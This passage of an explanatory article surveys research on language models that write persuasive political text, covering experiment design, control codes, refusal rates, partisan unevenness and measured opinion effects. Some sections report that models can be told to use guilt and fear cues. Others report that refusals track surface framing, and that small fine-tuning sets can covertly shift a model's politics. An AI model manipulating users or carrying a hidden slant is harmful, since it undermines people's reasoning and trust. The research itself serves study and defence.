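# Persuasive political text written by language models: control, measured effects and safeguards

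## What persuasive machine text is and how its effect is measured

Persuasive machine text is writing that a language model produces to influence someone's opinion. A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Developers train the program on an enormous body of writing, and it can produce new essays, letters and replies by adding one predicted word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to follow instructions, and an instruction can specify which side of an issue to argue. The same model can argue for abolishing the death penalty and, a few seconds later, for keeping it. A text's stance is the side it takes on an issue, for or against.

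Persuasive machine text can be a fixed message that a person only reads, such as an article or a leaflet, or part of a conversation. In a conversation, the model replies to what the person writes, so it can answer objections. People used pamphlets and doorstep arguments to persuade long before computers, but one program can now write fixed messages or hold conversations on almost any subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults.

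Researchers often test models on divisive questions such as immigration, which make a hard test partly because people already have views on them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) write that people tend to argue back against information that contradicts a strong belief in order to keep that belief, which can shrink, cancel or even reverse the message's effect. For their own experiments, they chose immigration and the place of teachers' political views in the classroom because Americans disagree sharply about both.

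The other reason is that fair arguments exist on each side. Checking a calendar settles the date of an election, but no similar check settles whether the death penalty is right. One reader may accept every documented wrongful conviction and still think some murders deserve death. Another may agree with that but not trust the state to identify the murderers. Both have good replies to anyone who tries to persuade them. By contrast, one of the claims that *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested on Americans was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few respondents can have had a settled opinion about that, so a large shift on such a claim is weak evidence of how the same kind of text would affect opinions on abortion.

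### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence other people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. This definition is broad enough to include sermons and advertisements. It also covers a text against the death penalty that lists innocent people whom courts had sentenced to death, tells the reader where to check the cases, and concludes that an irreversible punishment is too dangerous to use. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call the kind of influence in this last example rational persuasion. Its aim is open, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the reader's scrutiny.

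On their account, manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Suppose a man mentions that his sister was murdered, and the model replies that he cannot have loved her very much if he opposes execution. The reply tries to persuade him through guilt, without a false statistic or any argument about punishment.

Deception is manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief, for example by citing an invented study in which each execution prevents fifty murders. Lying is narrower because it requires a false statement, at least in the dictionary definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives and then criticises. A writer can deceive with true statements, for instance by quoting murder figures from a single well-chosen year. The word "deliberately" makes the definition of deception harder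 to apply to machines. A model may produce a wrong figure that nobody asked for or wanted, which is only an error under that definition. The difficulty does not arise if the person running the model ordered the falsehood.

Philosophers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) differs slightly from the Google DeepMind group in describing manipulation as overlapping with persuasion and often covert, so that the person does not realise how someone is shaping their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes problems with each simple definition. If manipulation is hidden influence, the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices. If it is trickery, the definition leaves out peer pressure, which need not create a false belief. If it is any appeal to something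 other than reason, the definition includes far too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, and by the same reasoning neither is an accurate and upsetting account of a botched execution.

A change of opinion looks the same on a questionnaire whether or not manipulation produced it, so Akbulut and colleagues measured opinion change and manipulation separately. They asked people for their opinions and had a second model search the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear. When they told Gemini 3 Pro, the model under test, to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people strengthened or switched their views on public policy, so the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether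 the model was manipulating people.

A persuasive effect is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong, because campaigns exist to change minds and can do so with true claims made under their own name. Argyle and colleagues point out that politicians and policies in a democracy succeed or fail by their ability to persuade people, and they cite the view that relying on persuasion rather than coercion sets democracy apart. They add that the fear of demagogues dates back to ancient Greece.

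### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments share one design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the death penalty should be abolished", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random either to a treatment group, which reads the message or holds the conversation, or to a control group, which does not. Afterwards everybody rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion after treatment between the two groups:

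persuasive effect = average in the treatment group afterwards − average in the control group afterwards

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked three questions about each issue and averaged the answers, since slips and passing moods can affect a single answer. Participants also explained their opinion in their own words, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then immediately answered the three questions again. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses the same before-and-after arrangement of three 0–100 sliders.

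The measurement depends mainly on random assignment. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, party, stubbornness and traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them must come from chance or the treatment. Dropout can bias this comparison. If a model irritates people who disagree with it so much that they quit, those who stay will look persuaded. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of the *Levers* participants left after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

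What the control group does also matters. In the persuasion experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each saw four paragraphs of argument and one control paragraph on a subject like coral reefs or lighthouses. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with a model about something non-political, so both groups spent time talking to a machine. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues turned over cards with one-sided text, so their results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This effect should be smaller than one measured against text on an unrelated subject.

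A hypothetical experiment shows why a control group is worth including. Researchers recruit 2,000 people who scored below 50 on the statement "the death penalty should be abolished". Half talk with a model that argues for abolition, and the other half, the control group, chat with it about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the death penalty | 30 | 42 | +12 |
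| Conversation about gardening | 30 | 35 | +5 |

The persuasive effect is 42 − 35, or 7 points. The full 12-point rise overstates it by about 70%, because the gardening group rose by 5 points though nobody had argued with them. Recruiting only low scorers catches some people who answered lower than they normally would, and their answers drift back up when they are asked again. This drift, called regression to the mean, must also be present in the other group.

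A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect. If the second questionnaire came a month later, after a notorious murder had been in the news, the gardening group might fall from 30 to 24 while the group that heard the case for abolition stood at 31. The effect of the conversation is again 7 points, the difference between the two groups, because without it the second group would have fallen too. Comparing only that group's answers before and after would show a change of one point and make the conversation look like a failure.

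*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a raw change of this kind, in which the average attitude score rose from 50.06 before the conversation to 60.73 after it. These two scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise the persuasion caused. Even a comparison with a control group can be distorted, because people who have just heard an argument may guess which answer the researchers want and give it, while control participants whose topic was gardening have no such answer to guess.

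Some researchers leave out the questionnaire before reading. Goldstein and colleagues asked each respondent about four topics without showing them an article and about two more after they had read an article on each, then compared people who had read an article with people who hadn't. Random assignment is enough to make that comparison fair, and measuring people's initial opinions would mainly make the estimate more precise.

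### Why two 20-point effects may not match

Persuasion studies report their results in "points", which can mean either a shift in average agreement on a 0–100 scale or a change in the percentage of people who support a policy.

A newspaper could report two very different results as a 20-point effect. In another invented group of 100 people, 20 have an agreement score of 45, just short of support. If a message moves those 20 people to 55 and leaves everyone else unchanged, the share of supporters rises by 20 points, but average agreement rises by only 2. If a message instead moves 100 firm opponents from 10 to 30, average agreement rises by 20 points, though none of them becomes a supporter.

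The data of Goldstein and colleagues allow a rough check of how much this matters. Without an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with the propagandists' claims; after an article by GPT-3, a model from 2020, 43.5% did. That is a gain of 19.1 points in the share who agree. Respondents had answered in five steps, from "strongly disagree" at 0 to "strongly agree" at 100, and the step from "neither" to "agree" is worth 25. If the whole gain had come from people taking that one step, the average would have risen by less than 5 points. (The researchers analysed the averages too and reached similar conclusions, but the two figures are not interchangeable.)

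The apparent size of the effect also depends on the measure within a single recent study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI systems beat championship debaters by 4.6 points on average agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The second difference looks much larger, but it is based on how many opponents changed sides and excludes everyone who was neutral or already agreed.

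That restriction alone can change a result considerably. In the *Levers* experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who had disagreed beforehand, whose opinions could move further toward the position being argued.

Some studies measure persuasion in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues counted "flips" across the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 does not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. It found that a conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points and raised support for the petition by 0.15 standardised units, meaning 0.15 of the typical spread in the measure.

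When Hölbling and colleagues tried to pool the literature, they found outcomes measured on five-point, seven-point and 101-point scales and as yes-or-no answers. They converted all of these to standardised units, which puts the results on a common scale but doesn't remove the difference between asking what people intend to do and asking what they think. Some studies had asked readers only how effective they found the message, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion.

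### Reading the results

Any estimate from a sample has some chance error, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how much. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The 4.6-point lead over the debaters had an interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Most of these experiments are also preregistered, which means the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the results. This makes it hard to search the results afterwards for whichever outcome best supports the theory.

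Most participants are volunteers from online survey companies such as Prolific, who receive a small fee ($3 in the study by Argyle and colleagues). Goldstein and colleagues turned away people who failed attention checks and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, so their figures describe attentive readers. People who receive a real leaflet may not read it as closely.

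## How a model is made to argue a chosen side

A language model trained only to predict text will continue an essay on the death penalty in whatever direction the opening suggests. Someone who wants a case for abolition can write a first sentence against executions, but the rest may not agree with it. Controllable generation is more dependable because the user sets the topic, stance or other properties of the text in advance. In 2020 this required a specially trained model that could handle a handful of topics, but a user can now do it with a sentence of ordinary English.

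### Control codes

The older method relied on control codes, short labels placed before a text. Keskar and colleagues used them in their 2019 language model, CTRL. Each passage in its training text began with a code, so the model learned what kind of writing tends to follow each code, and a user could then get a particular style or subject by typing its code. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) adapted CTRL to arguments in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*. Their version, Arg-CTRL, wrote single sentences on eight topics: abortion, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, cloning and school uniforms.

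An Arg-CTRL code specifies a topic, a stance (PRO or CON) and an aspect, the reason an argument rests on. The most frequent aspects in the researchers' sample of death penalty arguments were cost, innocent people, retribution, the murder rate and deterrence. People on the same side often have different reasons, and a sentence about the cost of death-row appeals will do little to persuade a reader who worries about wrongful convictions.

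Schiller and colleagues made the training data out of existing text:

1. They gathered up to 1.5 million documents per topic from each of two sources, a 2016 copy of much of the web and Reddit comments from December 2012 to May 2019.
2. They split the documents into sentences and threw out those that did not mention the topic or a synonym. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, then sorted the rest into arguments for, arguments against and sentences that were not arguments.
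3. Another classifier marked the words that carried the reason. It had learned to do so from 5,032 arguments in which crowd workers had picked out the aspects.
4. All arguments with the same topic, stance and aspect went into one file under one control code. Each file held between 15 and 1,500 arguments, which kept common reasons from swamping rare ones.
5. They fine-tuned CTRL on these files, meaning that they trained it further on this smaller, specialised collection. One copy learned from the web text and another from Reddit, always with the code in front. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

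An ordinary language model learns p(x_i | x_<i), the probability of the next word given the words so far. Arg-CTRL learns

p(x_i | x_<i, c)

where x_i is the word at position i, x_<i stands for all the words before it, c is the control code, and the vertical bar means "given".

If the sentence so far reads "The death penalty is", a model given no code might assign "necessary" a probability of 6% and "inhuman" 4% (all numbers in this example are invented). With the code "death penalty CON inhuman", "inhuman" might rise to 30% and "necessary" fall below 1%, because nearly every sentence that followed this code in training opposed executions and contained the word "inhuman". The program picks a word, adds it to the text so far (x_<i) and recalculates the probabilities, keeping the code (c) in place throughout. The model has no rule defining CON and learned to use the label because it made the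 training text easier to predict. For this code, the web-trained model actually produced a sentence citing Amnesty International's view of the death penalty as cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment.

### How well the codes worked

Schiller and colleagues generated 7,991 arguments and checked whether each contained the requested aspect or a synonym for it. The rate was 79% for the Reddit model, 74% for the web model, and 8% for a comparison model trained on files that mixed the aspects together. In the comparison model's training text, 79% of the aspects occurred in only one argument, probably too few for it to learn the connection between aspect and argument. Most of the control therefore came from sorting the training text by aspect.

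The stance results, from the 2020 preprint, deserve more caution. A classifier rejected 13.8% of the Reddit model's sentences and 15.6% of the web model's as not being arguments. One sentence "for" cloning praised "clone skins", which sound like video game costumes. The match between the requested stance and the classifier's label gave F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines two rates, here the share of PRO requests that the classifier labelled "for" and the share of sentences labelled "for" that came from PRO requests.

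But the same classifier had sorted the training sentences, and its F1 score for telling the two sides apart was only 0.77. If it regularly misclassified some kind of sentence, the model would learn the mistake and the classifier would then mark the result as correct. The preprint lists the sentence with the highest predicted quality for each topic and each model, sixteen in all, and at least four of them argue the wrong side. A code meant to produce support for the death penalty produced the argument that only abolition can guarantee that no innocent person is executed. Both models' top-scoring "PRO" sentences on gun control praised guns.

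Predicted quality is also an imperfect measure. Schiller and colleagues used a scoring model trained on other researchers' data to predict whether people would recommend an argument for a friend's speech. It gave the web model's arguments an average of 0.76, the Reddit model's 0.71 and a set of human arguments 0.75. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. It also gave 0.99 to a sentence that falsely claimed abortion raises the risk of breast cancer by 50% and causes schizophrenia, so a confident sentence full of figures could apparently score well even if the figures were false.

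For the conference version of their paper, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2021) had two language-technology researchers compare 100 generated arguments with arguments from debate websites. The researchers judged the generated argument at least as convincing in 33% of the comparisons. This figure is rough, because they agreed about persuasiveness on only 62% of the pairs. They found 83% of the generated sentences fluent.

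### Counter-arguments and the question of misuse

A system with separate codes for stance and aspect can also generate counter-arguments, which Schiller and colleagues treat as arguments that discuss the same aspect from the opposite side. Their classifier identifies the aspects in the original argument, and Arg-CTRL then receives each aspect with the opposite stance. In one example, the original argument was that school uniforms are expensive and affect individuality, so Arg-CTRL received codes for PRO arguments about expense and individuality. It generated arguments that a uniform costs little more than an ordinary shirt and shorts, and that uniforms help students express their own style without being judged.

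This demonstration uses two hand-written arguments and does not measure how often the method succeeds. Flipping the stance also doesn't ensure that the reply is true. One reply to an objection about nuclear waste described spent fuel rods as "not very radioactive", which is badly wrong.

The 2020 preprint covers misuse in a paragraph of its appendix, which mentions biased debates and disinformation. The 2021 version has a full ethics statement, in which Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that someone could generate arguments for only one side and have bots spread them on social media. They reply that people can already do this with search engines for arguments, and that open access helps others develop ways to detect machine text. Their own results gave some support to the search-engine point at the time, since sentences retrieved from the human-written collection resembled the arguments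 on debate websites slightly more than the generated sentences did.

Arg-CTRL's developers also point out that it could not handle unfamiliar topics. Given a topic outside the eight it was trained on, it repeated the input in nonsensical ways, so they thought its widespread use for fake news rather unlikely. This was a fair description of Arg-CTRL, but the next kind of model did not have the same limitation.

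*Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* released its code, data and models with some restrictions. The download page for the trained models, *Weights for Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020), permits research use only. *Training Data for Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) sets the same limit on the training text but exempts the arguments the models had already generated. Those arguments would have been the most convenient part of the release for anyone who wanted ready-made one-sided sentences.

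### Choosing the kind of reasoning

Saha and Srihari (2023), in *ArgU*, built a generator with one control code for an argument's stance and another for its argument scheme, the specialist term for a pattern of reasoning. The schemes include arguing from consequences, from a rule or principle, and from an authority. For example, two opponents of the death penalty can start from the same facts but use different schemes, one appealing to the principle that the state must not kill and the other to what human rights organisations recommend. Most of the generator's 69,428 training arguments came from the web and Reddit collection that Schiller and colleagues had released.

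The user also gives ArgU a few phrases to include, such as "mandatory death sentence" and "human rights around the world". One version of the system first writes a template with gaps and then fills them in. When asked to argue from principle against the death penalty, it wrote that a mandatory death sentence violates international human rights law. When asked to argue from principle in favour, it wrote that there is no such violation. When asked to oppose the death penalty by appealing to authority, it wrote that human rights advocates have long called for abolition. When asked to support it in the same way, it wrote that human rights supporters of a bill regard the bill as a step towards mandatory death sentences.

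Saha and Srihari call these arguments factual, but they measure factuality by how faithfully a sentence uses the supplied phrases. Requesting an argument from authority is enough to make ArgU generate a claim that a human rights group supports such a bill, and ArgU has no step for checking whether any group ever did.

Two evaluators read 50 test cases from several versions of the system. The argument took the requested side in 78–80% of cases with both codes and 65% without the stance code, so the stance code clearly had an effect. The scheme was right in 83% of cases with both codes and 79% without the scheme code, a difference of about two cases in 50. The scheme code may have added little to what the supplied phrases and the stance already implied.

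The worst failures involved negation. In one case, ArgU was supposed to argue the PRO side on abortion using a pair of phrases about reproductive rights and stopping people from having abortions. It generated the claim that banning abortion is an important step towards reproductive rights. Saha and Srihari suspect that the model had learned to associate negative wording with CON and did not account for the word "stop".

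### From codes to plain requests

Models that follow instructions don't need sorted files. In post-training, the extra training that teaches them to do this, they see many kinds of requests with suitable replies. The formula for Arg-CTRL still describes how such a model writes, except that c is now the whole request. The request can combine a topic, stance and aspect that never appeared together in the training data, and it can also specify a length or tone. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues could cover 707 issues in the *Levers* experiments, compared with eight for Arg-CTRL. Developers can also post-train a model specifically to change opinions, but a model can argue a chosen side without that training.

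A request can be a single sentence, as in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which asked for a convincing argument for or against policies such as gender quotas in parliament or a ban on lobbying. Control codes are now used mainly in training research. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) paired political answers with labels for four editorial slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, to test whether the label "UNBIASED" would later make the model's answers more even-handed.

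Instruction-following models generally argue the side they are given. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 American participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Some received advice on how to persuade, and others were only told to persuade.

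In the first experiment, every model accepted the task in every conversation. In the second, where the models argued against whatever the participant already believed, the only refusal came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which discussed both sides with one participant instead of trying to persuade them. Both experiments used ordinary policy disputes, and a model that will argue about college fees may be more likely to refuse to argue about abortion.

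### When models refuse

Other recent measurements of refusal run from zero to 100%, largely because researchers asked for different things.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is the broadest test of everyday requests. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair written from opposite political sides. Some prompts asked for an argument or a persuasive essay, others for a story, a joke or an analysis of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% and Grok 4 refused almost none.

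Models can be more likely to refuse when a user asks directly about a contested topic than when the user argues about it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations with direct questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next highest, in 8.8%. When the user argued instead, no model refused more than about 1% of the time. A model's reluctance to answer a question about abortion is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to argue about it.

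Models from at least some companies refuse far more often when asked for bad arguments. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models for personal attacks, changes of subject and "what about" replies against 80 claims. Some requests only named the trick, while others added that the user was running a political campaign.

| Model | Refused the simple request | Refused when told of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
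| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% |

The claims themselves hardly mattered. Average refusal rates for the 80 claims, which ranged from the result of a football final to the abolition of the Electoral College, stayed between 19% and 30%. Changing how the request was framed could move a single model's rate by almost 100 percentage points. Kanke concludes that refusal depends mainly on surface features of the request. If so, it will catch users who announce a campaign and miss those who keep quiet about it. (Two other language models scored the answers, and no human sample checked their scores.)

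*Framing the Narrative* (2026), by contrast, found that refusals depended heavily on the topic. When the prompt included a short biography of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of requests about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. For abortion, Gemini refused 30% and GPT-6 Luna 17%. Both results can be right, because Kanke asked for fallacies every time, which may have triggered refusals largely regardless of topic. The rate for college fees in Chen and colleagues' experiments can't be assumed to hold for every divisive issue.

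A model can also comply only partly, for example by writing the requested essay but including a fair paragraph for the other side. A campaign would probably regard that as a partial failure, though it doesn't count as a refusal. Anthropic found that 46% of Claude Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged opposing views, compared with 31% of Llama 4's. These figures describe particular configurations. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its public chat service, which customers who build on the model directly may replace, within the company's usage policy.

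### Uneven treatment of left and right

A model that accepts requests from both sides may still do better work for one of them. Anthropic's test therefore scored even-handedness, meaning whether both requests in a pair received similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, but it also graded a sample with GPT-5, and the two models' even-handedness grades matched 92% of the time.

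Models do worse on a stricter test. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each subject. They scored the answers for helpfulness and for consistent rhetoric, including where the caveats went and which side had to meet a higher standard of proof. GPT-5.5 scored 76% for helpfulness but 38% for consistent rhetoric, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and 41%. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered criticism of particular laws and movements, but it answered the same request about Christianity with a list of ten harms.

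Both the pairs and the scores can be disputed. Reagan and Obama did different things, so accurate criticism of the two may differ in length and severity. The consistency score measures how far two answers diverge, but not which side benefits. It is good evidence that models treat paired subjects differently, but weaker evidence that all of the difference is bias.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to make its answers more even-handed. They rewarded balance and helpfulness together because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge or refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the request has. Qwen3-14B's consistency score rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. This kind of training makes a model fairer to the two sides without making it less willing to argue for either. The rise in helpfulness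 suggests that it makes the model more willing.

The effect of this unevenness on readers is harder to establish. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four models had larger effects when they argued for the more Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 26 percentage points when it argued for that position and by 12 when it argued for the other. But each model argued against the participant's existing view, so opponents of each policy received the liberal arguments and supporters received the conservative ones. The models may argue better for liberal positions, or the opponents of these two policies may have been easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the result may also be specific to the two issues or to people who volunteer for online surveys.

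The language of the questions and the role a model is given also affect the political views it expresses. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian leaning when researchers questioned models in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models a political persona before a questionnaire. A right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model in the intended direction, while a left-libertarian one had mixed effects on the economic answers of smaller models. Both studies concern the opinions a model expresses, which are only indirect evidence of how well it argues an assigned side.

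### Changing the model instead of the request

Someone who wants a permanent slant can fine-tune a model, as Schiller and colleagues did, but with far less data. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers can shift a model's political alignment. The slant becomes part of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a user need not ask for it. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning brought models much closer to particular ideologies, and adding explicit prompts brought only marginal improvements.

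The slant may also spread well beyond the training topic. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One set of answers leaned right and another left, both in dry academic prose that was factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. The models' answers on criminal justice and the environment moved in the same direction as the economics answers. Even their advice on food and holidays shifted, though their answers to a control question about jigsaw puzzles barely changed.

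When the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, its answers leaned the same way but by less. The fine-tuned right-leaning model gave extreme replies to open questions about social groups 28% of the time, while the original model never did. A third version, trained on deliberately balanced economics answers, still ended up to the right of the original, so a developer can shift a model's politics unintentionally.

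## What fixed messages and conversations do to opinions

The earliest experiments on machine-written political text used fixed messages, and some measured only whether readers believed them. Kreps, McCain and Brundage showed people news articles written by a model or by a person. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, readers found the machine-written articles as credible as the human ones, or more so. The same paper describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five countries read true and false tweets. Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, and they recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for false tweets by people).

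Credible text is not always persuasive. A reader can trust every line of a report on a botched execution and still support the death penalty. To measure persuasion, researchers had to ask people for their opinions on the issue itself.

### Propaganda articles

Goldstein and colleagues did this in December 2021 with 8,221 American adults. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by the 19.1 percentage points mentioned earlier, and the original articles by 23.

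Much of that gap came from two of GPT-3's eighteen articles, which never made the claim they were supposed to make. Without those two, 45.6% of readers agreed, compared with 47.4% for the original propaganda, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement reached 46.4% when the researchers gave GPT-3 better-edited material to work from. When they also counted only the best of the three articles on each subject, it reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda.

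The 52.7% overstates what a propagandist could expect, though. "Best" meant the article that had persuaded the most people in the survey, and a propagandist choosing beforehand would sometimes choose wrongly. Taking the highest of three uncertain results also favours articles that scored well by chance.

Goldstein and colleagues raise another objection to their own comparison. They had to decide what the main point of each original article was, then gave that point to GPT-3 and asked respondents about it. If the original author meant to argue something else, the test was easier for GPT-3. They checked this by asking whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's did at least as well as the originals. This was a low bar, since only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy. The check also asks about the text rather than the point it argues, so it answers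 the objection only in part.

### Policy messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on more familiar subjects, such as gun control, in three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Some participants read a message written by the model, some read one written by a member of the public, and others read a model-written message that another person had picked out of five. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The table gives the persuasive effects in points on a 0–100 scale of support.

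| Policy | Machine-written | Written by lay people | Machine-written, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The study found no clear difference in persuasiveness between messages from GPT-3.5 and those from lay writers. Having a person pick one message out of five added 0.94 points on average across the two bans (confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88), so human selection probably helps, but this is not established. The study does not show how GPT-3.5 would have compared with a professional speechwriter.

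The messages on the two bans moved strong Democrats more than strong Republicans, whether a person or a machine had written the text. Machine-written messages also had a larger effect on people who already favoured the policy. Bai and colleagues estimate this difference at 0.05 points for each point of initial support, so a reader who started at 80 would gain about 3 points more than one who started at 20. That is large compared with the average effect of 2 to 4 points. At least part of the messages' effect was to make existing supporters firmer.

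About 94% of the people who read a machine-written message about assault weapons thought a human had written it. Compared with readers of human-written messages, readers of the machine's messages rated the writer as better informed, more logical and less angry, but saw less storytelling and originality. Readers gave these ratings after the text had or hadn't persuaded them, so the ratings are weak evidence about what made it persuasive.

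### Bigger models and single messages

The models in these experiments were soon out of date, and their successors might write much more persuasive messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested this in April and May 2024. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, including immigration, health care and criminal justice. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models of the time. Each of 25,982 American adults then read either nothing or one message of 150 to 250 words, written by a model or a human researcher.

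A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The preregistered analysis related this effect to model size as follows:

persuasive effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ 37.9 billion)

where size is the number of parameters, 37.9 billion is the average in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 2.3 each time a number grows tenfold. Every tenfold increase in size is therefore worth about 2.9 points. Going from 3 to 30 billion parameters takes 27 billion more, but the next 2.9 points take another 270 billion. This is what diminishing returns means here.

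Even this formula may overestimate the benefit of larger models. It predicts a gap of more than 4 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed the latter size for the two commercial models because the developers keep the real figure secret. In the direct comparison, however, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 was not significantly less persuasive than either commercial model. A curve that levels off sooner fitted the data better. Extended beyond the data, it predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion about 1.25 points.

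The likely reason is basic competence at the task. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and above 2.5 the effect rose steeply. None of the other features they tried, including length, reading difficulty and emotional or moral language, predicted persuasiveness significantly. Small models often failed to meet these basic requirements, much as Arg-CTRL did when it argued the wrong side. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so a larger model couldn't score higher. This analysis was exploratory, and a correlation across 24 models can't establish that competence at the task caused the persuasion.

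None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. This limit may come from the format as much as from the models, since any writer is constrained by having only 200 words and a reader who asks no questions. It also applies only to increases in model size. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, notes that nobody had trained these models specifically to persuade, and that conversation, tailoring or repetition might shift the limit.

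### An average that hides the differences

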